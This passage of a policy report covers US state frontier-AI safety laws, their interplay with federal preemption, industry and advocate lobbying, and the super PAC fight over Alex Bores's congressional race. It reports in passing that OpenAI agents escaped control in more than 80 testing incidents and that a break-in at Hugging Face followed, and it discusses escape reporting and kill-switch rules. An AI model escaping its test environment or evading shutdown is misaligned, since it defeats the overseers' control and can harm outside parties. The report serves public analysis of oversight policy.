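SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported in February that the accusation concerned the model GPT-5.3-Codex and that OpenAI denied any violation. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 has become public since then, but that doesn't show that companies have complied, because incident reports are confidential and California's first annual report on them is not due until 2027.

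California's largest known action against a frontier developer is the suit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards, and it calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, Barmann (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

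Several allegations resemble breaches of SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and failing to comply with its own internal policies. But SB 53 may not apply if the statements concern ordinary security rather than catastrophic risk, or if the policies are not part of the published framework. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limits because it prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in general. Bonta could still try to use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful practice.

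The older law also offers different remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled, the total could be far larger.

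Those incidents also show how little the state learns through mandatory reporting. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, and it told the attorney general's office about the larger number during an investigation. SB 53 did not clearly require developers to report a loss of control in which nobody was hurt.

Other states have also acted without a frontier AI law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states pressing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Barmann reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. So far, lawsuits against AI developers have relied more on general consumer and nuisance law than on SB 53.

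### What could separate the laws or hold them together

DIGIT's power to write rules is the most likely source of new differences. New York could require reports of serious escapes from a test environment even when nobody is hurt, while California and Illinois would have to amend their statutes to do the same. Companies could adapt to such a rule fairly easily by sending New York more information.

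A "kill switch" requirement would be a larger change. Hochul raised the idea in September 2026, but it predates all three laws. CSIS traces it to SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, whose requirement that developers be able to shut down their models was among its most controversial provisions. The California Assembly's analysis shows that a 2025 draft of SB 53 required developers only to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, not to maintain that ability. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

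If New York did require a kill switch, a company would probably build it into its systems everywhere, since being able to stop a model only in New York would make little sense. Developers who publish their models' weights cannot switch off copies that other people run, so they might have to choose between publishing the weights and operating in New York. That choice would also affect people in other states, who had no vote on the requirement.

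Sharing incident reports could bring the states closer together, but New York's statute makes this easier than Illinois's does. DIGIT can probably send New York's reports to regulators in other states. Illinois may send its reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means agencies of Illinois. The proposal to use financial regulators' existing platform would therefore work best for New York's reports. It would help states such as Utah and Pennsylvania more than California or Illinois, which should receive many of the same reports directly from the developers.

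The clauses that accept federal rules in place of state ones could eliminate much of the duplicate reporting, but their conditions differ. California's and New York's clauses cover only incident reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its whole act, to the extent that the federal requirements cover the same duties, but only if the federal measure requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A federal reporting rule without audits could therefore satisfy the incident-reporting requirements in California and New York but leave all of Illinois's requirements in place.

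### Federal preemption

Congress could preempt the state laws, replacing them with federal law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not do that alone. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the ban. The draft also proposed federally licensed auditors for large developers, so a later federal law based on it might meet Illinois's condition.

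Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. This would cover the transparency and reporting duties common to all three state laws, as well as Illinois's audits. Revisions that Trahan summarized on 19 November would instead let more protective state laws stand. The federal rules would then be a minimum, and if they were weaker than the state rules, Illinois could probably keep its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline. The bill was still pending at the end of November. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

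## How did AI companies, trade groups and safety advocates respond?

Technology companies and their trade groups fought the June 2025 bill, but some of them accepted the RAISE Act once Hochul had agreed to rewrite it using the language of California's SB 53. In 2026 OpenAI went further and endorsed Illinois's stricter law. Safety advocates generally supported the state laws, but several thought New York had given up too much.

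### The campaign against the June 2025 bill

On 12 May 2025, a month before the vote, eight trade groups and think tanks, including NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, sent New York's legislative leaders a joint letter opposing the bill (R Street Institute, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). They argued that mandatory testing and audits would slow every release and hurt small developers most, and that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not predict. They also warned that the bill would make New York a "de facto national regulator", because it applied to developers wherever they were based.

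The letter criticized the March version of the bill. Within a month, the sponsors had removed two provisions it opposed, the annual audit and the fines based on computing costs. The groups also feared that developers might need official approval before releasing a model, but the bill that passed had no approval step. Their objection to the Empire AI exemption was stronger. They asked why any of these models should be exempt if they were dangerous enough to regulate. The final law still has that exemption.

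Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and universities, objected on behalf of developers who publish their models' weights. Such developers cannot supervise the copies that other people run, so the alliance called the duty to guard against misuse "unworkable" and predicted a "de facto ban" on large open models in New York. The objection had some merit under the June bill, because a court might have found it an unreasonable risk to release weights that nobody could recall. It has much less under the final law, which lets each developer determine through its own framework what it may release. The alliance also called the number of computing operations a bad measure of risk because small models were catching up with large ones, though that could also be a reason to regulate small models.

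The alliance also bought advertisements, which cost about $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. The article lists Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and a number of universities as members of the alliance, though membership alone doesn't show that a university approved of the ads. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that a start-up lobby, the American Innovators Network, planned to spend at least six figures against New York's AI bills. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The bill's sponsors said in a press release that opponents spent "millions", but gave no breakdown.

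Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, also had reservations. After the vote, its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill defined a safety incident too broadly, allowed too little time to report one, and could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations, which would endanger smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on computing and that courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations. He added that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. Hochul later narrowed the definition and cut the fines in her rewrite, but the sponsors kept the deadline.

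Gounardes responded to the industry by telling Route Fifty that the bill's opponents "would not put their kids in the car without a seatbelt". The comparison supports having some safety rules, but it doesn't show whether this bill's rules were clear enough to follow.

### Why some opponents welcomed California's wording

Six days after the vote, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, said RAISE and several other bills would "squander" New York's position as a leader in AI. On the day Hochul signed, Tech:NYC called the agreed version "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The industry uses "patchwork" to mean state rules that differ so much that a company has to satisfy each one separately.

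Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists obtained the changes by arguing that state bills should be uniform. SB 53 was already law, so matching it also meant adopting its milder terms. A company that cared only about uniformity would have been equally satisfied if both states had adopted New York's release ban. It is therefore unclear from Tech:NYC's change of mind how much it valued the matching text and how much it valued the lighter duties.

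OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the version Hochul agreed to. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Anthropic had taken a similar position when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, writing that federal rules would be better but that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

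### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI at first tried to limit state rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to shield American companies from "overly burdensome state laws". According to PYMNTS, OpenAI also asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

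OpenAI's first position in Illinois also drew criticism. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills on who should be liable for an AI catastrophe (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The bill OpenAI backed would have let developers escape liability. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Lehane later said that supporting the whole bill had been an oversight and that OpenAI never wanted the liability shield. In May, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, including its annual audits. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support that bill.

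Lehane calls the new approach "reverse federalism". OpenAI wants several large states to pass matching laws that Congress can then adopt, instead of waiting for Congress to set a rule for the states. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Lehane said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the only open question was what kind of law they would pass. A developer can hardly stay out of all three states, which lawmakers estimate have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

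This approach was modeled on data privacy, where technology lobbyists helped pass nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Many privacy advocates regarded those laws as giveaways because they kept people from suing over violations. Lehane says OpenAI is asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to win public confidence.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published in June 2026, proposes a federal law that would build on the three state laws and preempt state rules on the same risks. It would also add federal testing of the most capable models before release. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the safety-minded commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this could be an acceptable bargain if the details were good.

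Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. Calvin had been one of OpenAI's sharper critics, and the company had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. He said the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset", perhaps because OpenAI had realized that its earlier approach was failing. Forkast (2026) links OpenAI's support for regulation to the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in may help explain why OpenAI endorsed four California AI bills on 9 September, but not why it supported SB 315 two months before the break-in happened.

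### What does a large developer gain from uniform laws?

Matching state laws save a large developer some duplicated work and hold its competitors to similar duties. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claimed to follow. The largest benefit to the developer is probably that a common text limits what the next state requires. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists a published framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements of a state law. He warns that adding more could lead to "policy creep".

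This interest is sometimes compatible with safety. Shared definitions make it easier to compare incidents across states, and the common standard can become stricter, since Lehane's list includes audits, which neither California nor New York requires. But the interest conflicts with safety when a state wants a stronger protection than the companies have accepted, as has already happened in Massachusetts.

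On 24 July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. The section would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Illinois's auditors do not have to assess such risks directly. Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, supported the section, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI urged Massachusetts to consider an annual audit like Illinois's and warned against "fragmented oversight".

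OpenAI reasonably argues that federal experts should do this testing. Judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may require classified information, which state officials and many private evaluators lack. But no federal law yet requires such tests, so a state that waits for Congress gives up outside testing for now. Even under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal testing body could recommend precautions but not stop a release, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the testers missed their deadline.

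Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it already pays for outside testing and would lose little if the law made its rivals pay for it too. Still, its position has changed considerably since Clark complained about the June bill. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency laws were not enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His position is closer to the release ban New York dropped than to the law it enacted. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting "are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

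The Massachusetts section may still fail. The House version of the bill has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill lapses if they don't finish by 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

### The case against state rules

Some investors and free-market analysts reject state leadership altogether. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that states may police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, but that Congress should set the rules on how companies build models, because those rules affect the whole national market. It says a patchwork of state rules would burden start-ups with compliance costs that larger companies can bear more easily. American Innovators Network's *How California just got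 AI regulation all wrong* points out that hospitals in Texas and energy companies in Missouri use models developed in California.

The cost argument is weak against these laws. Most start-ups never train a frontier model, and those that do are exempt from the heaviest duties until their annual revenue passes $500 million. The laws could still raise start-ups' costs indirectly if a large developer withheld an open model or passed on its expenses. Larger companies have other objections. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that SB 53's detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities, although the law lets developers redact both.

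The warning about conflicting duties also needs qualifying. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills nationwide, including over 130 in New York (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*), but only three states have enacted the full set of frontier duties, and those largely match. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, raised a more specific problem with Illinois's audits, telling a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a test it had promised, but would struggle to judge whether its precautions were "appropriate".

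Thierer's political objection is harder to answer. "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he told Congress. Lehane's plan relies on California, New York and Illinois doing roughly that. Both men think a few large states can set terms for the rest of the country, but they disagree about whether that is acceptable while Congress does nothing.

Not every free-market institution opposes the state laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because detailed rules cannot keep up with such a fast-changing technology. For example, only new legislation can change the threshold of 10^26 operations, while a company can add a newly discovered danger to its framework within weeks. But a company can weaken its framework just as quickly if it publishes a justification,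 so Bailey's argument is stronger for transparency as a first step than as a permanent substitute for minimum requirements.

### What safety advocates thought of New York's law

A week before the signing, more than 150 parents urged Hochul to approve the June bill without changes. The final law differed from that bill, but The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which helped organize the parents' letter, praised New York's legislators for standing firm against the industry. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, applauded both California and New York but told Andrews that their laws were only "the starting point".

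Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered down the law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Lehane himself said that OpenAI had particular success through Hochul and Newsom, who worried that their states might lose AI business if their laws were too strict. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had outsized influence, and Hochul's office did not comment. The effect of OpenAI's lobbying is hard to judge because Hochul also had her own objections to the bill.

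Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape Illinois's law and called it "a huge step forward". But he told Dougherty that a company could keep every promise in its framework and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge how risky a model is and whether it is ready for release.

Bores's claim that SB 53 "is not the ceiling" has partly held up since December. Illinois copied New York's 72-hour deadline and higher fines, and added audits. But neither state has so far gone beyond SB 53 by forbidding the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

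### The fight over Bores's seat in Congress

Bores ran in 2026 for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, and the AI industry spent heavily on both sides. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future made Bores its first prominent target that November and described the June bill as part of a patchwork that would help China win the AI race. Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, told CNBC (2025) that if the donors feared regulation by people who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves".

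Leading the Future later accepted the modified RAISE Act but kept opposing its sponsor, Bores, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The group says it favors AI regulation led by Congress, and it accused Anthropic and its investors of trying to buy the seat for Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic supported him. Brad Carson, who runs one of them, Public First, said it had raised $30 million from other organizations before Anthropic gave $20 million.

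Leading the Future spent $8.15 million opposing Bores, and groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, with 35.0% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1%. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* reported that the race was the second most expensive House primary on record.

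NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. But Lasher had supported the RAISE Act in the Assembly and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". On election night, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either.

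About 74% of voters chose one of two candidates who had backed the law, so the result does not show that voters rejected it. It does not show that they supported it either, since many probably voted for other reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to American voters.

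The effect of the money is also hard to isolate. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind Lasher, whom observers already expected to win. That and Leading the Future's spending total about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores.

A super PAC can also fail to persuade voters in one district and still frighten legislators elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group Chamber of Progress signed the May 2025 letter against RAISE, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Illinois offers a little evidence that the signal was weak. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously while the campaign against Bores was under way, and only five senators voted no. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, so Illinois legislators had less reason than Bores to fear a campaign against them.
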